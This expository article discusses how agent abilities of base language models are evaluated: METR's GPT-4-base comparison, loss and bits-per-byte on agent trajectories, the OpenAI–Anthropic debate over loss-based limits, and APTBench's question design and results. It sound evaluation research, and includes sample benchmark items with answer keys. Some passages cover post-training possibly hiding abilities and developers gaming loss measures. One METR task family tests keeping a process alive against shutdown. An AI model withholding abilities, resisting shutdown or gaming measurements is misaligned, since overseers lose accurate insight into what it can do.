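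Once an attempt is under way, the model's own earlier turns work like further examples. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models writing a new reply paid unusually high attention to the words at the same position in their earlier replies. They take this as a sign of imitation, though the attention pattern is only a correlation. Shortening the history also improved results. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across eight agent environments with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six turns. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 64.6 to 66.0, and it did better on household tasks with the full history.

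Those were post-trained models, but base models get stuck too. Qin, Huang and colleagues saw them issue the same command repeatedly, and Yao and colleagues reported the same pattern with PaLM-540B. This is related to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, except that the repeated action can be sensible the first time, as when a model reads the same file five times in a row.

Stopping generation at the closing command tag prevents invented tool output only if the model writes that tag correctly. If the model omits or misspells it, the model keeps generating and may invent test results. Unless the scaffold discards that turn, later steps will build on it.

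Malformed actions are especially common early in training. After the first stage, the scaffold could parse 88.8% of the turns written by the internal model of Qin, Huang and colleagues. If these errors were independent, only about 21% of thirteen-turn attempts would be free of them. After the second stage, which included instruction-following text, the scaffold could parse 99.4% of turns, so under the same assumption about 93% of thirteen-turn attempts would be free of errors in format. The model still fixed only 10% of the bugs at that point, so formatting was no longer the main reason for its low score.

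### Not knowing when to stop

A fixed string such as "Problem:" can end the answer to a short question, but whether an agent task is finished depends on the state of the work. The demonstration about prices ends when the function's own tests pass, so a model that copies it would submit the date-parser repair after step 8, one step before the full test run reveals the broken invoice module.

Qin, Huang and colleagues found that some base models submit before editing any file. More often, the models don't submit at all. On SWE-bench Verified, two base models formally submitted in 21% and 27% of attempts. Their post-trained versions, which ran in a different scaffold, did so in 52% and 89%.

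The first of those base models nevertheless fixed the bug in 34% of attempts. That is more than the share of attempts it submitted, so the grading must have counted edits from unsubmitted attempts. The model's score would have been much lower if the scaffold had graded only submitted work.

### METR's test of GPT-4-base

In March 2024 METR published a comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training on agent tasks. It wanted to estimate how much an agent could still improve after a safety evaluation, so that evaluators could leave a suitable margin. The 195 tasks belonged to 12 families:

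| Category | Task families | Tasks | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and computer systems | Programming puzzles; copying a web game; building a web server; repairing servers; cloning a voice; keeping a process alive while another program tries to shut it down | 41 | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | Very easy hacking exercises | 2 | 2% |
| AI research | Fine-tuning an image classifier | 1 | 1% |
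| Question answering and reasoning | GAIA assistant tasks; GPQA science questions; rough numerical estimates; optimising an unknown function | 151 | 61% |

METR ran a task three times if its family had fewer than ten tasks, which also tripled the task's weight. Every agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs.

The basic scaffold had a short prompt that explained the situation and the format for actions, and it could run Bash commands and Python code. For GPT-4-base, METR added a few-shot demonstration of an agent at work to the prompt. The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks (the ranges are 95% intervals). The post-trained version from June 2023 reached 30±6% in the basic scaffold. With more tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, it reached 38±6%, but the increase wasn't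 statistically significant.

OpenAI's post-training made a much bigger difference than METR's work on the agent. Its effect was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agent behaviour before testing it.

However, METR said it had spent only "a day or two" trying to improve the base model's prompt, and thought better results were likely possible. It had also chosen some task families because an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at them at least occasionally, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

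The 5% score is so low that it may largely reflect trouble delivering answers. GPQA questions, which normally come with four options, made up 20% of the score. If METR kept the options, an agent that guessed on every GPQA question and failed everything else would also have scored about 5%.

In October 2025, Qin, Xi and colleagues called it "not feasible" to run base models on real agent tasks from beginning to end. A year later, Qin, Huang and colleagues did so. Their best model reached 38% on SWE-bench Verified when given a text format suited to base models and a few opening steps from another agent. The tasks differ from METR's, and newer base models have often trained on agent records, so better prompting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

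### The dispute over safety tests

Safety evaluators disagree about whether testing the base model helps. Some fear that post-training hides abilities without removing them. They compare it to training a chess program by rewarding it for close games but punishing it for winning. The program would learn to lose to its trainers but might still be able to beat them. If post-training works like this, tests of the finished model could miss a dangerous ability, so it would be sensible to test the base model too.

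Others reply that this comparison doesn't fit most of the abilities in question. Developers want models to be good at software engineering and at working as agents, so post-training strengthens those abilities. A finished model may refuse to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or make little effort, but the base model would probably do badly on such open-ended tasks too. These researchers would rather test a "helpful-only" model, trained to do whatever the user asks as well as it can, with no safety restrictions. Some who want base-model tests accept that a helpful-only model would score higher, but are uneasy about creating one.

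A third view is that a base model performs better when the test looks like its training data. Most chess games in that data, for example, are lists of moves in standard notation, so a model may play better when it continues such a list than when a user asks it for a move in a chat. Some evidence from agent tasks supports this view. In tests by Qin, Huang and colleagues, changing only the text format changed one base model's success rate more than sevenfold.

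For software work, the evidence favours the reply. METR's comparison is weak because little time went into the prompt, but the two base models that Qin, Huang and colleagues tested also scored lower than their post-trained versions, at 34% against 49% and 38% against 74%. However, these are abilities that developers try to improve, and the figures don't show whether a base model would reveal an ability that post-training had taught the finished model to withhold. A base-model test would also miss an ability that post-training had both strengthened and hidden, since the base model never had the stronger version. A base model that succeeds at a dangerous task is still informative, particularly if the finished model refuses it.

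### What a few-shot failure proves

A success shows that the model can do the task with that prompt, provided the examples didn't give away the solution. A failure is harder to interpret, and a few failures are weak evidence even about that prompt. If a model fails the date-parser repair in all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Sampling settings also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues found that a base model with no examples scored 6.61 on first turns when it always took the most probable token, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL's three examples.

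Failure with few-shot prompts also doesn't show what a model could learn from fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues tried four kinds of prompts with smaller PaLM models on questions that required facts from Wikipedia. Examples that combined thoughts with searches gave the worst results. After fine-tuning on 3,000 records of successful attempts, the same approach gave the best results, and the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the four prompts. Some of that improvement may be new learning rather than ability the models already had.

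The record of a failed attempt can help show why it failed. If the model never closes its command tags, the evaluator learns almost nothing about whether it can repair a date parser. But the model might instead write valid commands, read the line about Python 3.6 and call the built-in function anyway. If this keeps happening with other examples and sampling settings, it is fair evidence that the model, with its present weights, doesn't reliably use what it has read.

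## Measuring how well a model predicts code and recorded agent runs

An evaluator can still test a base model that never closes its command tags by measuring how well it predicts existing text, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The evaluator takes a text the model has not seen, such as the full record of another agent's date-parser repair, and measures how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. Likelihood scoring uses the same probabilities to choose between listed answers, while this method combines them into one number for how well the model predicted the whole text.

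Measuring how well a model predicts a recorded run doesn't require anyone to write wrong answer options. A single pass over a long record also yields tens of thousands of small measurements, whereas a full attempt at the task yields one success or failure. Two early checkpoints that fail every repair can therefore still get different scores. The main weakness is that the average weights every token equally, while the outcome of a long task may depend on a few dozen of them.

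### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The measurement is the average loss that pre-training reduces, computed on new text. Researchers also call it log loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, computes it with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = e^(average loss in nats)

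A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens.

Both figures are averages per token, and models cut text into tokens differently. A tokeniser (the program that does the cutting) with a large vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, and each of them is usually harder to predict. Bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, don't have this problem, because a file has the same number of bytes whichever model reads it. Evaluators therefore convert the total loss to bits and divide it by the length of the file:

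bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Take an invented trajectory of 400,000 bytes and two models with different tokenisers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the trajectory | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Average loss per token | 0.60 nats | 0.72 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Total loss | 60,000 nats | 57,600 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.216 | 0.208 |

Model B scores worse per token, but it is the better predictor because it needs fewer bits to encode the same file. The uncompressed file takes 8 bits per byte, so either model could in principle compress it to less than a thirtieth of its size.

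The choice of unit also matters for the base-model losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the losses for this.

Bits per byte still can't be compared across different texts. Part of any trajectory is unpredictable even for a perfect model, such as random file names and the number of seconds a test took to run. Another part is almost fully predictable, such as a file that the agent prints for the third time. If a model scores 0.22 on one collection of trajectories and 0.30 on another, the second may simply contain more random identifiers.

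### Scoring a recorded run

The developers of IQuest-Q1, an open model released for command-line work, track this measure during pre-training and mid-training. They compute bits per byte on held-out agent trajectories, and *IQuest-Q1* describes the result as a fine-grained signal that complements tests on whole tasks. A lower value means that the model gives more probability to what competent agents did. (They combine it with separate tests of single abilities.)

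Cursor measured loss on code instead. One of its criteria for choosing Composer 2's base model was how well each candidate predicted the company's internal codebase. Finished code captures less of an agent's work than a trajectory does. A codebase contains the repaired date parser, but not the search for it, the failed test at step 9 or the decision to run every test before submitting. But finished code doesn't reflect any particular agent's habits, and a company with a private codebase has a large supply of text that other developers' models probably weren't trained on.

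To run such a test on trajectories, an evaluator needs some that were not in the model's training data. Holding back whole projects is safer than holding back individual trajectories, which is not enough because two runs on the same code repository share most of the files the agent opens. When the evaluator doesn't know what the training data contained, choosing test material by date can help. Ivanov, for example, tested openly released models only on text from after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the comparison.

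The score also depends on which agents produced the trajectories. Agents have habits, such as how they phrase a plan or which command they use to print part of a file, and a model trained on runs of the same agent will predict those habits well without being better at repairs. Including runs from several agents reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because a capable model that would go about the repair in an unusual way is still penalized for every token where it differs from the record.

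The evaluator also has to choose which tokens to score. Tool output makes up much of a typical record, and scoring it can be useful because predicting which test will fail after an edit requires some understanding of the code. But most tool output is file contents, boilerplate and numbers that nobody could guess, and these tokens can outweigh the agent's choices in the score. Scoring tool output also favours models trained to predict it. Singhal and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss and Peng, Zhang and colleagues kept them in, so a comparison of two models trained in these two ways would partly measure that difference in training.

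Scoring only the agent's own tokens comes closer to measuring how well it would act. The evaluator keeps the tool output in the context but leaves its tokens out of the sum and its bytes out of the divisor. An evaluator could also select individual tokens, to score commands without the thoughts that precede them. The IQuest developers do this kind of selection in training, where they mark individual tokens to include or leave out, regardless of the message's role.

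The format of the recorded runs can also skew comparisons between models. IQuest's mid-training data uses a chat template that keeps some of the special markers for reasoning and tool calls. A model trained on these markers predicts them almost perfectly, so it scores better at every turn than a model that hasn't seen them. The markers are also hard to count in bytes, because one tokeniser may encode a marker as a single token while another splits it into characters. Using plain-text headings instead avoids most of these problems.

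The checkpoints being compared must also get the same amount of context. If the evaluator cuts a 100,000-token trajectory into 8,000-token pieces so that an early checkpoint can read it, the edit at step 11 may land in a different piece from the line about Python 3.6. The test then can't measure whether the model uses that line. A later checkpoint that reads the whole trajectory would get a better score partly because it saw more.

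With these choices fixed, the evaluator runs every checkpoint over the same trajectories and compares the results. The evaluator must also decide how to combine trajectories of different lengths. If total bits are divided by total bytes, one very long run can outweigh ten short ones. Averaging the results of individual trajectories gives each task the same weight. The two methods can rank checkpoints differently if one checkpoint is better mainly on long runs.

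Whatever the choices, this remains a recorded-state test, in which the model never has to live with its own mistakes.

### Thirty tokens among 100,000

Suppose that 30 of the 100,000 tokens in the example decide whether the repair succeeds. They might be the tokens that pick a hand-written fallback over the built-in function at step 6 and the ones that return a plain date at step 11. One checkpoint gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and a later checkpoint gives each 0.9. The total loss falls by

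30 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 17.6 nats

which is 0.03% of the original 60,000. In bits per byte the change first shows in the fourth decimal place. But if the model samples its tokens and the rest of the record stays the same, the chance of getting all 30 right rises from 0.5³⁰, about one in a billion, to 0.9³⁰, about 4%.

Routine text can easily have a larger effect. If the later checkpoint has also learned the layout of test reports, and the probability it assigns to each of 500 boilerplate tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.94, this lowers the total loss by about 22 nats, more than the improvement on all 30 decisive tokens. The total loss could even improve while the checkpoint got worse at the decisive tokens. If two checkpoints differ by 1%, or 600 nats, raising the probability of the decisive tokens from 0.5 to 0.9 would account for only 3% of the difference.

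The example exaggerates how much the probabilities of the 30 decisive tokens affect success. A model that always takes its most probable token would write all 30 correctly whether it gave each a probability of 0.51 or 0.9. An agent can also miss a decisive token and repair the damage later. The probability of the complete record doesn't indicate whether a model would succeed. For Model A it is e^−60,000, effectively zero, but a capable model may well finish the task by one of many other routes.

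Leaving out the tool output makes the improvement somewhat easier to see. If the agent wrote 15,000 of the 100,000 tokens, at an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, the total loss on those tokens is 7,500 nats. The same improvement lowers that total by 0.23%, which is eight times the percentage with tool output included but still easy to miss.

In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary perplexity is a poor guide to how well models use long contexts because it averages over all tokens, and only some of those depend on distant text. They identify these key tokens by comparing each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only a short stretch before it. Perplexity over the key tokens alone tracked scores on long-context benchmarks much better than ordinary perplexity did.

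In the date-parser repair, the tokens of the fallback should become more likely when the configuration file from step 4 is in the model's context, so this method might pick them out. It would also pick out a file name that the agent copies from the listing in step 1, because the name depends on distant text, even though it decides very little. The method was built for reading tasks and may not find the decisive tokens in agent records.

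A more direct check is to edit the record. The evaluator changes "3.6" to "3.12" in the configuration file, leaves everything else up to step 6 alone, and measures the probability of the built-in function in both versions. A model that uses the line should assign the function a much lower probability in the original. How common the function is in public code affects both versions equally, so it has little effect on the comparison. However, somebody has to find the requirement and write the edit, whereas measuring average loss requires no knowledge of the task.

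### From lower loss to better scores

Ivanov's study gives the most direct evidence on whether base-model loss predicts what the finished model can do. It covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenisers, and compared it with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

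A linear formula based on base-model loss and release date fitted the scores closely (R² = 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). At equal loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models' scores rose over the same period, and is the percentage in the title of Ivanov's post.

The two inputs together explain 90% of the variation, so loss alone may explain less. With only 19 models, a few of them could strongly influence the formula. The index is also general rather than specific to agents. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice barely changed the main result. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, though losses on single datasets agreed less consistently. The exact text may therefore not matter much for ranking quite different models, but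 it could matter a great deal for comparing two checkpoints from one training run, which are far more alike, particularly if they differ mainly in how much agent data they were trained on.

Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 is weaker evidence. Codebase loss was only one of several criteria, and Cursor built Composer 2 on just one of the candidates, so we can't tell whether the runner-up would have made a worse agent.

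### OpenAI's case for a shared measure

Pachocki argues that developers should use loss to track how fast predictors improve, as well as to choose between checkpoints, because most modern AI techniques use the intelligence of an underlying predictor. OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they reveal its progress to competitors, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal, which goes beyond reporting, as a system of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

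According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures are in nats per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

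These small changes in average probability accompanied very large changes in ability, which is a reason to watch loss closely. But people learned which abilities came with which loss only afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 likewise doesn't specify what a model at that level will be able to do.

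Critics have also questioned the data. The test set comes from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. This could happen if recent models train on more code, and so improve faster on a code test than they do in general. Ivanov reached much the same conclusion with web text as with code, which is evidence against this explanation, but tested only open models, none of them OpenAI's.

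### A break in the loss but not in the capability indices

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the faster decline doesn't depend on it. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up from about seven times to a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

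A sharp bend can occur without research speeding up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which gw thinks METR's analysis should have included. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Then a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, delivered the results of two years of research at once, and larger training runs could follow quickly because the computing power was already available. On this account, the slope after February reflects delayed progress arriving together and would flatten again. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

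The flat part of the curve is consistent with this explanation. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

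Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, which both combine benchmark scores, speeds up in early 2026. If these indices measured the same thing as loss, the bend in loss should appear in them too.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation on December 5. According to Techkoll, they proposed that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length or check its work. The benchmarks behind both indices let models write as much as they need, so more effective use of tokens can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. If the balance between the two kinds of progress shifted over time, the curves would bend at different points. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its full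 reports.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also observes in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not reduce the model's perplexity. Base-model loss therefore does not measure the ability to work something out in writing, which agents rely on. In the date-parser repair, the agent writes a thought before every command, runs tests and responds to the results, so loss may miss even more of the benefit of further output on long tasks than on exam questions.

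### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. However, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by how they set up training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

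The evidence for the first drawback comes from models with similar base-model losses and very different scores on a capability index that Anthropic computes. oaoage lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Base-model loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports these scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The two models' losses differ by about 0.2%, which suggests that they share a base model or have closely related ones. If so, the comparison is close to an experiment in which only the later training changed.

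The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the public version of the index, found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on that version since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two indices aren't identical, but they are close for these models. Epoch AI gives o1 142.67 and o3 147.06 (90% interval 145.34 to 148.51).

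GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against ranking models by loss, because it predicted text better than o3's base model but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a milder version of the first pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

An extreme example illustrates the second drawback. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A developer that wanted to keep a model's loss above a limit could look for subtler ways to make it predict the test set badly. A team selecting checkpoints may be tempted to do the opposite, since training on records in the test's format can lower trajectory loss without making a better agent.

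On the third drawback, Ivanov's rough figures suggest that capping base-model loss would at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that the trend among open models also holds for the leading closed ones, which Ivanov calls far from given. Developers would still improve post-training. Lorica relays another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic would rather follow several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

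OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so the two curves show only how fast each company's loss has fallen, not whose base models predict text better.

### What a loss can forecast about an agent

Most of these objections matter less to a training team that will give every candidate the same post-training. GPT-4o and o3 differ in what came after pre-training, which the team would hold constant across its candidates. A clear difference in trajectory loss between two mixtures is then useful evidence, provided that neither mixture contains more text in the test's format. The team can infer little about the decisive tokens from a tiny difference, whichever mixture has the lower loss.

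To forecast the finished agent's score, a forecaster needs to know the base model's loss, how the developer will train the model further, and how many tokens it may write when working on a task. Ivanov's formula uses the release date as a stand-in for the further training, which works only while training methods keep improving at the usual pace. A jump like the arrival of o1 would make its forecasts too low. Outsiders often can't tell from announcements how much of a result comes from pre-training and how much from later training. DeepSeek (2026) credits the benchmark results of its V4.1-Flash model to both new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and a base-model loss would capture only the effect of the pre-training methods.

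An unusually low loss gives a safety evaluator reason to test a model carefully before anyone trains it further. The tests are still needed when the loss is no lower than last year's, because GPT-4o's loss was also about 0.904, and a forecaster who assumed that equal losses mean equal abilities would have failed to predict what o1 and o3 could do.

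## Turning recorded agent runs into short questions

Average loss gives a decisive edit the same weight as a line of boilerplate. An evaluator can instead pick out the decisions in a recorded run and ask the model about each one separately. Qin, Xi and colleagues built APTBench (for "agent potential") on this idea in October 2025. It has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research, in which an agent searches the web to answer a question or write a report. The questions require no sandbox, because the base model only has to write a letter, a command or a short answer.

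### From a run to a question

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect tasks, along with successful attempts at them by people or agents. Human reviewers confirm that the agents' attempts really solved the task.
2. Choose what to test: planning, action, or a single ability that the work depends on, such as locating a bug or citing a source. Qin, Xi and colleagues call the last kind "atomic abilities".
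3. Cut the record after step T. The task and the first T steps become the question, and the plan or action at step T+1 becomes the right answer.
4. Choose a format. If several answers could be right, the question lists options, of which one is best. If the answer is short and definite, the model writes it out.
5. For multiple choice, produce the wrong options, usually by having a language model damage the right one.
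6. Have people check the questions.

In a multiple-choice question, the recorded step only has to be better than the other options, even if it isn't the only good step. The quality of the question therefore depends heavily on whether the wrong options really are worse.

### A question from the date-parser repair

To make a planning question from the date-parser repair, an evaluator could cut the record after step 5, when the agent has read the parser, the configuration file and the parser's tests. For repair tasks, Qin, Xi and colleagues take the wrong options from later steps of the same run, which gives a question like this:

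- (A) Run every test in the project.
- (B) Edit the parser so that it tries a second format.
- (C) Read how the invoice module uses the parser.
- (D) Call the parser on a timestamp again to check that it no longer crashes.

The prompt ends with "The correct next step plan is (" and the model supplies the letter. The answer key lists B, the recorded step 6. A and D make little sense before anyone has changed the code, so a model can rule them out without understanding date parsing.

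Option C is harder to dismiss. In the recorded run, the agent read the invoice module only after its edit had broken it. A more careful agent might have looked for other callers before editing and would have avoided the failure at step 9, but the question counts that choice as wrong. The published sample has the same weakness. Its right answer is to rerun a script to check whether the bug is gone. One of its wrong answers is to correct a method that the recorded agent did correct a few steps later, so a model that already recognized the fault and chose to fix it would lose the point.

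This question also doesn't test whether the model remembers that Python 3.6 must stay supported. Options taken from later steps would never use the built-in function, because the agent never planned to use it.

### The software questions

| Task | What the model does | Source | Format | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up: plan | Chooses a plan for installing a project | README files | Multiple choice | 437 |
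| Set-up: command | Writes the next command | README files | Written | 1,084 |
| Set-up: error | Chooses a remedy for a failed installation | GitHub discussions | Multiple choice | 147 |
| Repair: plan | Chooses the next step | Agent runs | Multiple choice | 243 |
| Repair: command | Writes the next command | Agent runs | Written | 241 |
| Repair: location | Chooses the faulty piece of code | SWE-bench Lite | Multiple choice | 283 |
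| Repair: fix | Chooses the change that fixes the bug | SWE-bench Lite | Multiple choice | 232 |
| Repair: test | Chooses a test that reproduces the bug | SWE-bench Lite | Multiple choice | 1,060 |

The set-up questions come from 489 code repositories that accompany papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Qin, Xi and colleagues chose recent projects to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. They treat each README, the file that explains how to install and run a project, as the record of a person's successful set-up. A language model extracts the steps and commands, then makes wrong plans by reordering steps, leaving out essential ones or adding harmful ones. The questions about errors start from 640 closed GitHub discussions that each had a well-liked answer, and 147 of these discussions concerned installation.

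For the last three rows, the right answers come from the human-written fixes and tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same collection of bugs as SWE-bench Verified. The wrong fixes were written by language models and failed when run. A failed run is stronger evidence that an option is wrong than a reviewer's opinion.

Only the 484 questions on plans and commands in repairs, 13% of the software part, come from recorded agent runs. The set-up questions are based on READMEs, which show how their writers think the installation should go but contain no error messages or second attempts. These questions therefore test knowledge of a procedure more than the ability to respond to results.

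### The deep-research questions

The deep-research part relies more on recorded runs. For questions with a short, definite answer, Qin, Xi and colleagues had agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web. One question was which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 had attended. The agent first searches for the election result, then for the winner's education, then stops. A language model discarded runs with wrong answers, and human reviewers then checked that the answer was in the pages the agent had retrieved. Without the second check, a run could count as a success even if the answer came from the training data of the agent's model and not from the search.

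These runs yield 1,031 questions about the next step and 350 about the final answer. In the next-step questions, the wrong options depend on what the agent did. If it ran a search, for example, they may include opening an irrelevant page, moving on before finding what it needs, ending the task, or calling a tool with the wrong parameters.

The other questions concern long reports:

- In 298 questions, the model chooses the best outline for a report.
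- In 214, it chooses the best of four finished reports. The right one comes from a commercial research agent. The others are copies that a language model has damaged in accuracy, logic, readability or coverage.
- In 362, it gets a report and a web page, and has to pick out which of six statements in the report the page supports. Up to three can be right.

### Prompting and scoring

Most questions follow three solved examples, but those about finished reports follow two. The repair questions about plans and commands are among the longest, at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. If a prompt exceeds a model's limit, the test program truncates it. *Youtu-LLM* gives a limit of 40,960 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, so this model must have answered many of the longest questions from an incomplete record. The models always choose the most probable next token, so repeated runs give nearly the same answers.

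APTBench uses three scores. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right. Exact match gives a point only if the written answer is identical to the recorded one. For research answers there is also ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Suppose a model answers the question about the president with "Saratov State Vavilov Agrarian University", a name that appears in one of the retrieved pages, while the expected answer is "Saratov State Agrarian University". Exact match gives it zero. All four expected words appear among the model's five, so ROUGE-1, computed as the balance of precision and recall, gives it

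2 × (4/5 × 4/4) / (4/5 + 4/4) ≈ 0.89

The overall scores are unweighted averages of columns, regardless of how many questions each column covers. In the software part, the 147 questions about installation errors therefore count as much as the 1,060 about tests. In the deep-research part, four of the eleven columns measure the same 350 final answers, in two languages and with two scoring rules.

### Results for fourteen base models

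Qin, Xi and colleagues tested fourteen base models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters. These are nine of them:

| Base model | Software | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.27 | 28.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.75 | 40.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.62 | 42.35 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.60 | 45.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.85 | 51.32 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.27 | 58.64 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.93 | 61.56 |
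| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.01 | 66.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 52.56 | 53.12 |

The smallest Qwen3 model scores far below the other three, which have similar scores. (Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.) Qin, Xi and colleagues conclude that agent abilities emerge at a critical model size.

Part of what emerged may simply be the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 35% to 72% on set-up plans and from 17% to 62% on installation errors. These two question types account for 70% of the increase in the software average, and both are multiple choice with lettered options, a format that some base models handle badly. On locating bugs, choosing fixes and choosing tests, the two models were within three points of each other.

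Size doesn't explain the results of other small models either. Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B scored 22.73 and 24.34 on the software part, about the same as Qwen3-1.7B and about 15 points below Qwen3-4B, which is only slightly larger. Qin, Xi and colleagues attribute this difference to training data suited to agents. That is plausible, but the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, including how much text they were trained on.

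### Columns that guessing could explain

A multiple-choice score means little without the score that guessing would give. The number of options is known for five of the question types:

| Task | Options | Expected from guessing | Range over 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next research step (English) | 6 | 17% | 42–87% |
| Report outline | 7 | 14% | 14–88% |
| Best report (English) | 4 | 25% | 27–95% |
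| Supported statements (English) | Up to 3 of 6 | about 2% | 3–54% |
| Bug location | 4 | 25% | 22–34% |

For supported statements, the guessing rate assumes that the model picks at random among the 41 possible sets of one, two or three statements.

The research questions separate models well, but the bug-location questions hardly do. With 283 questions and four options each, a model guessing at random would score between 20% and 30% in 95% of cases. Twelve of the fourteen models fall in this range, and the other two, Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi K2, both score 33.57%.

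This may be because the wrong options are pieces of code that overlap with the piece the human fix changed. A wrong option can therefore contain the faulty line and differ from the right one only in where it begins and ends. A model that has found the bug still has to guess how many of the surrounding lines the fix changed.

The largest group, the 1,060 questions about tests, has much the same problem. All fourteen models scored between 21% and 29%, with Qwen3-1.7B at 25.19% and Kimi K2 at 28.02%. Qin, Xi and colleagues don't say how many options these questions have, but if there are four, guessing would score 25% and no model did much better. Together, these two columns make up a quarter of the software average and add little to it except noise.

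Models do differ in how often they choose the right fix. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.43% and Kimi K2 65.95%. However, the right fixes have been public for years in the projects' code and in SWE-bench, so a large model may have memorized some of them. The right fix is also the only option written by a person, and a model might choose it for that reason.

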